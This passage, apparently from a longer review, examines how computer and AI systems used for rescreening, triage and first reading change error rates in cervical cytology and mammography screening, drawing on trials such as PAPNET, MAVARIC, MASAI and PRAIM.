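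Reviewers using PAPNET also classed some abnormal smears as normal. When Farnsworth's team tested it on 1,022 smears that screeners had already called abnormal, it led reviewers to the high-grade lesion or cancer in all 124 of the most serious cases, but they classed 112 of the milder ones as normal. These misses would have been a serious weakness if PAPNET had replaced the first screener, but they did no harm in rescreening because the laboratory had already identified those smears as abnormal.

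### The cost of each extra case

O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues (1998), in *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears*, tried PAPNET on 5,478 smears from US Air Force clinics. People had already passed them as normal at a first screening and a manual rescreening. After looking at PAPNET's images, reviewers sent 1,614 slides (29%) back to the microscope. Chang and Blank, in *PAPNET-Assisted Re-screening of Cervical Smears*, explain that 1,166 of those went back because the images showed no endocervical cells, whose presence indicates that a smear includes the area where most cervical cancers begin. On 22% of those slides, the cells were there but PAPNET had not displayed them.

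O'Leary's team changed six results from normal to borderline. One of the six women turned out to have a low-grade lesion. Each extra borderline diagnosis cost between $5,825 and $33,781.

Neuromedical Systems objected that military women were younger and healthier than the general population, and that finding anything after a double manual check was impressive. At the Sydney laboratory's rate, PAPNET reviewers in O'Leary's study would have found about 23 low-grade or high-grade lesions in the 5,478 negative smears, but they found none. The earlier manual rescreening had probably removed some errors that PAPNET would otherwise have found, although the women may also have had fewer lesions to begin with.

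A community hospital got a similar result without a double check. *Costs and outcomes of PAPNET secondary screening technology for cervical cytologic evaluation* (Brotzman, Kretzchmar and colleagues, 1999) reports that the hospital used PAPNET on 1,200 negative smears and found eight borderline cases and no definite lesions. At the Sydney rate, that many smears would have produced about five cases. PAPNET changed a similar share of diagnoses to the hospital's ordinary 10% rescreening, so it seemed to add little beyond what a person would find by examining the same slides.

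Using PAPNET on all the hospital's negatives would have cost $102,600 a year, compared with $11,977 for manually examining them all a second time. PAPNET results took an average of 13.9 days, compared with 3.9 for manual review.

### A quick look at every slide

British laboratories chose rapid rescreening, also called rapid review, which needed no computer. Castanon (2020) reports in *Technological advances* that they rescreened every negative or inadequate slide for about 60 seconds, instead of rescreening a tenth at normal speed. By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England used this method.

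Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, combined 14 studies of rapid review. Reviewers found an abnormality in 0.18% of the slides and a high-grade lesion in 0.02%. Only about 8.8% of their suspicions were right. At these rates, somebody has to re-examine roughly 2,000 of every 100,000 slides, and finding one high-grade lesion takes about 5,000 rapid reviews and 100 re-examinations.

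This was still better than thoroughly rescreening a random tenth of the slides, which would have found 4.7 times fewer abnormal smears and 7.9 times fewer high-grade lesions. In the worked example, random selection finds 14 cases, and 4.7 times that is about 66, nearly as many as the better machine finds. But spending 60 seconds on each of 100,000 slides takes about 1,670 hours, whereas fully examining 10,000 slides takes about 800 hours at the fastest pace American rules allow. Whether the machine is worth buying then depends on its price and the cost of a screener's time. This comparison is indirect because it combines results from different laboratories.

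### How the design differs from CAD

| | CAD in mammography | AutoPap 300 QC | PAPNET in rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first reviewer sees | The image, then the software's marks before the final verdict | The slide alone | The slide alone |
| Cases the machine analyses | Every mammogram | Smears passed as normal | Smears passed as normal |
| What it produces | Marks on suspicious places | A score that selects whole slides | 128 images from each slide |
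| How it could lower sensitivity | Reviewers drop suspicions about unmarked places, or search less carefully | First screeners relax because they expect a second check | First screeners relax because they expect a second check |
| What a false alarm leads to | Often a recall, if the radiologist accepts the mark | A second examination of the slide, and further tests only if that person also sees an abnormality | A check under the microscope, and further tests only if the abnormality still seems real |
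| What the laboratory or clinic learns about errors | Little, unless radiologists record a verdict before seeing the marks | Which first verdicts were wrong among the selected slides | Which first verdicts were wrong among all negatives, as far as reviewers recognise them |

The order of work explains much of the difference. Screeners had already reported their suspicions before AutoPap or PAPNET was used, so the computer's results could not lead them to dismiss a correct one. Radiologists using CAD were also supposed to read the image first, but the same person then weighed the computer's marks against that first impression. In the volunteer experiments on mammograms, people tended to stick with a verdict they had already given. A different person can rescreen the slide, without an earlier verdict to defend.

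False alarms also did less harm. In the worked example, rescreening 10,000 slides takes up the laboratory's time but does not in itself affect any of the women. When the second person reports more abnormalities, more women get further tests, and some of those women are healthy. Neither machine could prevent the second person from misreading a slide. CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* warned that a laboratory with one of these machines was not necessarily less likely to have a serious problem, because its staff still interpreted the smears.

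### If the first screeners relax

Screeners who know that a machine will check all their negatives may search less carefully, as Du-Crow's volunteers did when they expected computer marks. Farnsworth's team had the impression that their screeners became more cautious. But they did not measure the screeners' miss rate before and after PAPNET arrived, and people may be more careful while a new system is under study.

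Suppose the 200 missed cases in the worked example come from 1,000 abnormal smears, so the first screeners' sensitivity is 80%. The laboratory finds 814 of the 1,000 if it rescreens a random tenth, and 870 if it uses the better machine. If the first screeners relaxed and their sensitivity fell to about 71%, the laboratory would find only 814 even with the better machine, which would then have brought no benefit over random rescreening. With the machine that puts 35% of missed cases in its top tenth, a fall to about 75% would cancel the benefit.

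### Counting the errors that remain

Rescreening gives a laboratory direct evidence of its own mistakes, but scaling up the number found can give a wrong estimate of the total. If rescreening a random tenth of the slides finds 14 errors, multiplying by ten gives 140, which is too low because the second person missed six of the 20 errors in the sample. If the tenth selected by the better machine yields 70 errors, the same calculation gives 700, which is far too high because the machine selected slides that were especially likely to have been misread. A laboratory that uses a machine to find errors therefore still needs a random sample to estimate how many there are.

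Laboratories greatly underestimate their misses even when they rescreen random samples. According to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, most American laboratories that use rescreening report sensitivities well above 95%, although blinded studies put the true figure around 80%. Rapid review also leads to underestimates. Arbyn and Schenck used its results to calculate that first screeners missed only 2.0% of abnormal smears.

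The Montreal laboratory got a better estimate by doing the quick look before the full screening. Screeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears, and then a different person screened the slide fully without knowing the first result. The researchers used the abnormal smears found in the full screening to measure how often the quick look missed one, then used that rate to correct their count of smears the full screening missed. For example, if the quick look catches half of the known abnormal smears and also finds ten that the full screening missed, the corrected number of misses is 20.

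With this correction, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in one period and 88% in the next, and individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%. These figures may still be too high, because the correction assumes that the quick look catches smears equally well whether the full screening found or missed them, and the missed ones are probably harder to spot.

Laboratories can also measure how many errors the second examination catches by planting known abnormal slides among the negatives. At least two in Wales did this with rapid review, and Anthropic's staff later did much the same with transcripts.

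### What became of the two machines

PAPNET left the American market largely because of its cost per abnormal case and the trouble of sending slides away for scanning, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009). AutoPap lasted longer, but in a different role. NeoPath changed how AutoPap analysed slides, and in 1998 the FDA approved it for use before anyone had looked at the smear.

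## What happened when computers decided which cervical cells people saw first?

Using a computer to check negative smears adds to a laboratory's work. If the computer goes first, the laboratory saves time because people can look at fewer slides or at less of each slide. Screening was much faster this way in the main trials, but it found more high-grade lesions in some trials and fewer in others.

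### Unread slides and selected fields

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) describes two kinds of machine. One, AutoPap's successor, later sold as FocalPoint, scores each slide before anyone looks at it. It labels the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, "no further review", so the laboratory can report them as normal without anyone reading them. It sorts the rest into five groups by risk.

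Other machines direct the screener to a few fields of view, the small areas visible at one time through a microscope. The ThinPrep imager selects 22 fields on every slide, and a motorised microscope moves to each in turn. A later version of FocalPoint does the same with ten fields on each slide it has not filed. If the screener suspects an abnormality in any field, they must examine the whole slide; otherwise, the first reading ends there. Radiologists using CAD could still see the whole mammogram, but these screeners may see only a small part of the slide.

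### PAPNET as the first look

The British PRISMATIC trial used PAPNET for the first reading of smears instead of for rescreening. *Assessment of automated primary screening on PAPNET of cervical smears* (PRISMATIC Project Management Team, 1999) compared this with ordinary screening on the same 21,700 smears. Screeners used PAPNET's output to decide whether a smear was negative or needed to be examined under the microscope. Sensitivity was 82% with PAPNET and 83% without it, and the average time per smear fell from 10.4 minutes to 3.9.

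Specificity was 77% with PAPNET and 42% without it, which suggests that PAPNET reduced false alarms. Both figures are far below those of ordinary screening because the team sent 2,906 abnormal smears for independent review but only 298 negative ones. Most of the healthy women in the calculation were therefore there because of a false alarm. The two sensitivities are probably too high, since a review with so few negative smears could have found few of the lesions that both methods missed.

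*Computer system boosts accuracy of cervical testing* (Kmietowicz, 1999) reported that British laboratories could have PAPNET by the end of that year. But a British review published in 2005, and summarised by INAHTA, a network of health technology agencies, found too little evidence to recommend any automated system. The reviewers thought the machines were probably about as accurate as manual screening.

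### More lesions found in Sydney

By then many laboratories were switching to liquid-based cytology. In this method, the doctor or nurse rinses the sampling brush in liquid instead of smearing the cells on glass, and the laboratory then makes a slide with a thin, clean layer of cells. The ThinPrep imager works only with these slides.

Davey, d'Assuncao and colleagues (2007), in *Accuracy of reading liquid based cytology slides using the ThinPrep Imager*, studied 55,164 samples at a Sydney laboratory. Each sample provided a conventional smear, which a screener read by eye, and a liquid-based slide, which a screener read with the imager. Neither screener knew the other's result. When the two readings disagreed, the researchers looked up the woman's biopsy results.

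The imager readings led to the detection of 71 more high-grade lesions, or 1.29 more per 1,000 women, and to 170 more biopsies. Screeners also rated fewer of the liquid-based slides unsatisfactory (1.8% against 3.1%). In a separate study of the same screeners, the imager cut the average time per slide from 10.6 minutes to 4.7.

Davey and colleagues changed both the slide and the way of reading it, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the imager. The liquid-based slide was also at a disadvantage, because the laboratory made it from whatever cells remained after the smear.

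A smaller study by Roberts and colleagues, summarised by Kitchener's team, helps to separate the effect of the liquid-based slides from that of the imager. It compared three readings of 11,416 samples. There were 28 false negatives with conventional smears, nine with liquid-based slides read by eye and 14 with liquid-based slides read with the imager. Sensitivity for high-grade disease on the liquid-based slides was 86.8% by eye and 81.1% with the imager. The difference between nine and 14 could easily be chance, but the new slides seem to account for the improvement over conventional smears.

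### Fewer lesions found in Manchester

MAVARIC avoided this problem by comparing both ways of reading on the same liquid-based slides. The trial included samples from 72,837 women, nearly all from Greater Manchester's screening programme. Screeners read a randomly chosen third of the slides only by eye. They read the other 48,271 both by eye and with a computer, either FocalPoint or the ThinPrep imager. Those reading by eye did not know which slides would also be read with a computer.

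Each woman's follow-up depended on the worse of her two results. If it was borderline or low-grade, she usually had an HPV test and, if that was positive, a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. If it was high-grade, she went straight to colposcopy. The researchers could then compare each reading with the lesions that doctors found.

| Slides read both ways | By eye | With a computer |
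|---|---|---|
| High-grade lesions found (of 707 known) | 660 | 608 |
| Most severe lesions found, grade 3 or worse (of 404 known) | 379 | 361 |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Slides a screener could read in a day | 40–42 | 66–75 |

Screeners found 8% fewer high-grade lesions with computer assistance (95% confidence interval, 5% to 11%). If they catch 79% of lesions by eye, as an earlier estimate suggests, they catch about 73% with the computer. Specificity rose slightly, which suggests that screeners became slightly less willing to call a slide abnormal. By the simple d′ calculation, that change in threshold alone would have lowered sensitivity only to about 76%, so screeners also seem to have become worse at telling abnormal slides from normal ones.

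Reviewers re-examined 61 slides on which only the computer-assisted reading had missed a high-grade lesion. In 46, the selected fields contained abnormal cells that the screener had dismissed or overlooked. In the other 15, reviewers saw no abnormality in the fields, or FocalPoint had filed the slide. Kitchener and colleagues cite a similar review in which 31 of 37 missed slides had abnormal cells in the selected fields. As with CAD, people often failed to act on abnormalities the computer had shown them.

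Some of the missed cells lay at the edge of a field. A screener who reads by eye moves across the slide in overlapping strips, so a cell at the edge of one view is nearer the centre of the next. The fields the computer selects don't overlap, and they leave out surrounding cells that can help a screener interpret an odd-looking one. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the misses, because disagreements between the two readings did not become rarer over the three years. All five screeners who used the machines found the work more monotonous, and four preferred reading by eye.

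FocalPoint did much better at choosing slides that nobody needed to read. It labelled 22% of all slides "no further review", and these contained ten of 321 high-grade lesions, or 3%. A random 22% would have contained about 70. Among routine screening samples, the slides with this label contained only two of 222 high-grade lesions. These counts leave out any lesion that the manual reading also missed. In the trial, screeners still gave the labelled slides a quick look, but none of the 26 they flagged had a high-grade lesion.

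Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing computer-assisted reading because the time saved did not justify the lost sensitivity. The cost per high-grade lesion found was almost the same, at about £2,900 with a computer and £2,800 by eye. They thought that "no further review" deserved more consideration as a way to save staff time.

### Why the trials disagree

Differences in the standard of manual screening explain part of the disagreement. English guidelines limited screeners to five hours at the microscope a day, and laboratories used rapid review on every negative slide. American rules allow screeners to read up to 100 slides a day and require rescreening of only a tenth of the negatives. Hurried screening with little rechecking leaves more errors for a computer to correct.

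A study by Wilbur and colleagues in Kitchener's summary fits this explanation. It compared FocalPoint with manual reading on 12,313 slides. Sensitivity for high-grade abnormalities was 85.3% with FocalPoint and 65.7% with manual reading, while specificity was 2.6 percentage points lower with FocalPoint. FocalPoint also selected which negative slides were rescreened, so the result combines the effects of computer-guided first screening and the kind of targeted rescreening that had worked for AutoPap 300 QC.

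Wilbur's team also judged accuracy by expert review of the slides, without biopsies. Experts can tell whether a slide contains abnormal cells, but not whether the woman has a lesion that needs treatment. A Scottish evaluation randomly assigned about 110,000 samples to reading by eye or with the ThinPrep imager. Screeners reported high-grade abnormalities in 1.38% of samples read by eye and 1.45% of those read with the imager. The researchers concluded that the imager was safe and more efficient but, unlike MAVARIC, their evaluation did not compare lesions confirmed by biopsy.

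Several American laboratories reported more abnormal slides after they bought the imager. *Does the ThinPrep Imaging System increase the detection of high-risk HPV-positive ASC-US* cites one, described by Lozano, where high-grade results rose by 38%. According to Kitchener's summary, biopsies confirmed 83% of Lozano's high-grade results with the imager and 84% by eye. These nearly equal rates are evidence that detection improved and the laboratory did not just lower its threshold for a high-grade result, unless the women screened with the imager had more disease.

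The rule for examining the whole slide protects a woman only if the screener becomes suspicious of at least one selected field. Screeners who examine the whole slide at the slightest doubt will find more lesions but save less time. In MAVARIC, the first reading took about 5.3 minutes by eye and 1.3 to 1.6 minutes with a computer, so screeners evidently judged most slides from the fields alone. The quick second look at the whole slide gave them another chance to catch an error, but it did not make up for the lost sensitivity.

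### HPV testing takes over the first step

Many screening programmes have since replaced cytology with HPV testing as the first test, and now examine cells mainly when the HPV test is positive. Clinical trials had found that HPV testing protected better against cervical cancer than cytology did, according to *Organized primary human papillomavirus–based cervical screening* (Elfström, Eklund and colleagues, 2021). *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization now recommends HPV testing as the first test.

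The HPV test is itself a form of triage, since most women who test negative never have their cells examined. It doesn't depend on anyone spotting a few abnormal cells, and it makes abnormal slides more common among those that screeners see, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

### Current AI systems

Newer systems scan the whole slide and use AI to select images of suspicious cells. The Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA cleared in February 2024, shows the screener a gallery of these images, much as PAPNET did. *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* reports that review took an average of 70 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for the ThinPrep imager. Results from the two systems agreed about equally well with the laboratory's final diagnoses.

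*Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) covered 512,177 cases at a Dallas laboratory from before and after it adopted Genius. Each screener went from reviewing 74.5 cases a day to 94.7. The share of cases with borderline or worse results rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, but most of the increase was in borderline results. The share in the most serious group rose only from 0.51% to 0.57%.

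The researchers, one of whom works for the manufacturer, Hologic, interpreted the increase as better detection. Without biopsy results, it could equally reflect extra false alarms or a change in the women tested. The laboratory also kept an earlier safeguard, in which experienced screeners rescreened some cases in full through an ordinary microscope.

Other studies have compared people with and without AI more directly. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* describes a randomised observational trial in which the AUROC for detecting slides that were borderline or worse was 0.944 for AI alone, 0.959 for cytopathologists and 0.995 for cytopathologists with AI. The cytopathologists improved on the AI mainly by rejecting false alarms. Stanek-Widera and colleagues describe a multicentre evaluation among HPV-positive women, in which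 AI assistance raised sensitivity and specificity and reduced referrals for colposcopy. Junior cytopathologists benefited most.

These results are more encouraging than MAVARIC's, but Stanek-Widera's team still considers the evidence uneven and calls for more prospective studies. Some tests also use unrealistic mixtures of normal and abnormal slides. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) assembled 485 cases for *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, and 285 of them were abnormal.

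*The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* reports that, in a study of 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the slides that AI had classed as normal. Nearly all slides in screening are normal, so a system that missed many lesions could also reach that figure. A much more informative finding is that AI-assisted reading was more sensitive than manual reading for high-grade lesions.

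### Position or accuracy?

AutoPap found extra errors when it chose negative slides for rescreening, whereas FocalPoint and the ThinPrep imager lowered sensitivity in MAVARIC when they guided the first look. These results seem to suggest that when a computer is used matters more than how accurate it is, but the studies also differed in other ways. The early rescreening studies used conventional smears and mostly counted abnormal slides, while MAVARIC used liquid-based slides and counted lesions. NeoPath had also changed AutoPap's analysis before selling it for the first look.

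MAVARIC's figures allow a fairer comparison because they come from the same machines and slides. Computer-assisted reading alone would have missed 83 high-grade lesions that manual reading found, and found 31 that manual reading missed, for a net loss of 52. Adding it to manual reading would have gained those 31 without losing any, but would also have sent 98 more women without a high-grade lesion for colposcopy.

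This is good evidence that the arrangement matters, but the arrangements differ in how much work people do as well as in when the computer is used. Adding the computer means people read every slide twice, and a second reading by eye might also have found some of the 31 lesions. Using the computer for the first look cut reading time by more than two thirds, so some of the lost sensitivity may be due to haste. None of these trials randomly assigned the same machine to the first look or to rescreening while keeping the screeners' time equal.

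A test or machine that decides which cases people never see has to be accurate, though a mediocre machine can still be useful for rescreening. FocalPoint filed few slides with lesions unseen because it ranked slides well, and HPV testing succeeded as the first step because it was more sensitive than the cytology it replaced. If a machine only selects fields for a screener to view, the screener also has to recognise what is in them.

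## Has newer AI changed the result in breast screening?

In the main studies since 2021, radiologists using newer AI have found between 4% and 29% more cancers, often with little change in recalls. Earlier computer-aided detection (CAD) rarely achieved that. Researchers ran the new studies in working screening programmes in Sweden, Germany and Spain. But the clinics changed both the software and the point at which radiologists used it, so it is harder to say which change led to the increase.

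### What changed in the software

CAD only marked suspicious places. The newer systems give the whole examination a graded score, using deep neural networks that learn from labelled examples what cancer looks like. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the German company Vara trained its system on more than two million images. Radiology reports and biopsies supplied the labels, and radiologists outlined findings on more than 200,000 of the images. The system combines the scores of a woman's current images and any earlier mammograms into one number.

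Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each examination an overall score from 1 to 10, which a clinic can use to sort its work. Roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on 117,709 past examinations from Norway, each read by two radiologists without AI.

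| Transpara score | Examinations | Cancers the radiologists found | Interval cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 80,100 | 32 | 61 | 1 in 860 |
| 8–9 | about 25,600 | 63 | 49 | 1 in 230 |
| 10 | about 12,000 | 642 | 90 | 1 in 16 |

CAD made about 400 false marks for every true one. The newer AI gave its top score to about 15 normal examinations for every one with cancer. Marks and examinations are different units, but that doesn't explain such a large gap.

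The top tenth also contained 45% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found. The older software in Gilbert's British study marked only 17% of the cancers that were found later. The new software had a somewhat easier test, because Gilbert's team required a mark in the right place, whereas the new software only had to give the whole examination a high score. Still, 45% is higher than the 35% of missed cervical smears in AutoPap's top tenth, even though some interval cancers are not visible on the mammogram at all.

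Larsen's team then ran a later version of Transpara on the same examinations. The share of radiologist-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers, with which radiologists most need help, stayed at 44.5%.

### The MASAI trial

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

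1. Transpara scored each examination. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
2. The radiologist could see the score from the start.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
4. A separate flag identified roughly the top 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

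The researchers showed the score first to create what they call a "beneficial bias." Radiologists who know that cancer is common among high-scoring examinations should miss fewer cancers there, and those who know it is rare among low-scoring ones should raise fewer false alarms. This approach uses the prevalence effect but risks more misses among the cancers that the software scores low.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, completed the results after two years of follow-up.

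| Measure | Double reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,027 (1.9%) | 1,110 (2.1%) |
| Healthy women recalled | 765 | 772 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

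Radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval, 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more healthy women. By the simple calculation, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the reviewers and the software together were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In the Italian CAD test, d′ barely changed.

Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the software's extra-high flag, despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues reasonably see this as a necessary defence against false alarms, but some of the roughly 400 women the radiologists did not recall may have had cancer.

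The gain seemed to grow during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the detection rates for the first 80,000 women as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a gain of about 20%. Hernström's team suggests that radiologists learned to work with the software and to trust it. The figures imply that detection among the remaining 26,000 women rose to about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI but fell to about 4.6 without it. Learning can't explain a fall in the group without AI, so part of the growth in the gain was probably due to chance.

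### Many more cancers found, slightly fewer interval cancers

The trial's main purpose was to compare interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, or 12% fewer. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result narrowly met that standard, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

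The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89), fewer were larger than 20 mm (38 versus 48), and fewer belonged to the more aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). The differences are 10 to 16 cases, and the researchers report them only descriptively.

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer women had an interval cancer. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so roughly 65 of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years under ordinary reading. What those 65 were makes a large difference to the size of the benefit:

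- If all of them would eventually have become dangerous, the double readers missed them too, and should be charged with them. Their sensitivity was then about 62%, and AI raised it by 18 percentage points.
- If none would ever have done harm, they should not count in AI's favour. Sensitivity with AI was then about 77%, and the gain was 3 points.

The published gain of 6.7 points lies between the two. Levman made the first kind of correction for CAD. The second possibility is overdiagnosis.

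### Are the extra cancers harmless?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman. She then has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that she didn't need. No test can identify these cancers individually, so researchers look at which kinds of cancer were found more often.

In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. Radiologists found no extra low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the type most likely to be harmless, and 12 of the 21 extra DCIS cases were high-grade. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and interprets this as a sign of real benefit.

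That reply is only partly convincing. Screening is meant to find cancers while they are small and have not spread, but overdiagnosed cancers usually fit that description too. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the slowest-growing grade. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and six without. These cancers are aggressive and hard to treat, and finding them early is likely to matter.

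A better test is to follow both groups for years. If AI only finds cancers earlier, the number of cancers found in the women who had ordinary reading should catch up at later screenings. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI. This will complicate the test, because AI in later rounds could find harmless cancers in both groups and make their totals look equal.

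It is also unknown whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI reports included mortality or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

The German PRAIM study's use of software was much closer to the rescreening of cervical smears. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could choose to use a viewer with Vara's AI. Examinations counted as AI-supported if at least one of them used it.

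The viewer had two functions. It tagged more than half of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the software rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these examinations without any marks. If the verdict was normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region outlined, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the verdict. Eisemann and colleagues report what happened among 260,739 women in the AI group:

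| Step | Examinations | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| The software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 15.2 |
| A radiologist read it as normal, and the alert appeared | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| The radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 4.1 |
| The clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 2.1 |
| She had cancer | 204 | 0.8 |

One alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, and the clinics recalled fewer than two healthy women for each of these cancers. For CAD, the figure was about 19 extra recalls in Plano and 156 false recalls in Fenton's estimate. A radiologist who sees fewer than nine alerts per 1,000 women, many of them worth acting on, has little reason to make a habit of dismissing them. Even so, the radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts. The researchers did not yet know how many of those women had cancer and planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

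Eisemann's team writes that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because every examination had two readers and the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

Like AutoPap and PAPNET, the safety net can only raise suspicions about a case that has already been read as normal. It flags under 1% of examinations, while AutoPap sent back at least a tenth of the slides. But its alert goes to the person who has just made the decision and may stand by it, whereas the cervical laboratories gave the slide to somebody else. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Ng and colleagues in which another radiologist reviewed examinations that two radiologists had passed but the software had flagged. Detection rose by 7%.

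PRAIM also differs from rescreening because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group, but this count excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which would appear only later.

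### How far to trust PRAIM's comparison

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 17.6% (95% confidence interval, 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use AI, often after seeing the tag. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This left the AI group with too many easy, healthy cases. Without the adjustment, detection was only 8% higher with AI (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000), and there were 16% *more* recalls (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000).

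Eisemann's team had to abandon its original analysis and instead gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them normal. In simulations, this method removed the bias. The team also ran a check in which AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. This small difference is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so a fair-sized bias could remain. The research team also included Vara staff. PRAIM is weaker evidence for the 17.6% figure than for the claim that a safety net finds cancers with few extra recalls. It is good evidence for that claim because the alert counts don't depend on the adjustment.

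Overdiagnosis is a greater worry here than in MASAI. Most of the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women was DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

### AI as an independent reader

In both MASAI and PRAIM, the software could influence radiologists as they read. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study that prevented this during the initial readings. Two radiologists and an AI system made by the Korean company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women in Stockholm without access to the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it at a consensus meeting, where they could see the AI's score and marks, and decided whether to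 recall the woman.

Because all three read every examination, the researchers could work out what would have happened with any combination of them.

| Who reads first | Sent to the consensus meeting | Women recalled | Cancers found | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | +4% |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | −2% |
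| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | +8% |

Of the 269 cancers, both radiologists missed 19 that AI flagged, and AI missed 23 that at least one radiologist flagged. The radiologists' errors differ enough from AI's for each to be a useful check on the other. Adding AI as a third reader increased the number of cancers detected by 19, but it also led to 87 more recalls, fewer than five per additional cancer, and nearly 1,900 more discussions.

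Recalls stayed low in large part because of the consensus meeting. With one radiologist and AI, more examinations went to the meeting than with two radiologists, but fewer women were called back. The meeting may also have dismissed some real cancers. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists there were less inclined to recall a woman if they knew that two colleagues had seen nothing, in which case the study underestimates what AI can add. Because every woman had all three readings, the study can't show whether one combination leads to fewer interval cancers than another.

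Lehnen's team repeated the third-reader arrangement in 2023 and 2024 with 15,356 women in one German screening unit. They used Transpara, which the manufacturer said had the same algorithm as in MASAI. Two radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding AI raised the total to 115, a gain of 9.5%. Cases at consensus meetings rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838, or about 15 additional recalls for each extra cancer.

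Of the ten cancers that only AI flagged, one was DCIS and nine were invasive cancers of a slow-growing type called Luminal-A-like. AI missed 13 cancers, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive type. With so few cases this may be chance, and in MASAI radiologists using AI found more of both slow-growing and aggressive cancers. But if the pattern is real, adding AI as a third reader would mostly catch extra cancers that least need early treatment, and dropping a radiologist to pay for it could mean missing some of the most aggressive ones.

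### Examinations that no radiologist reads

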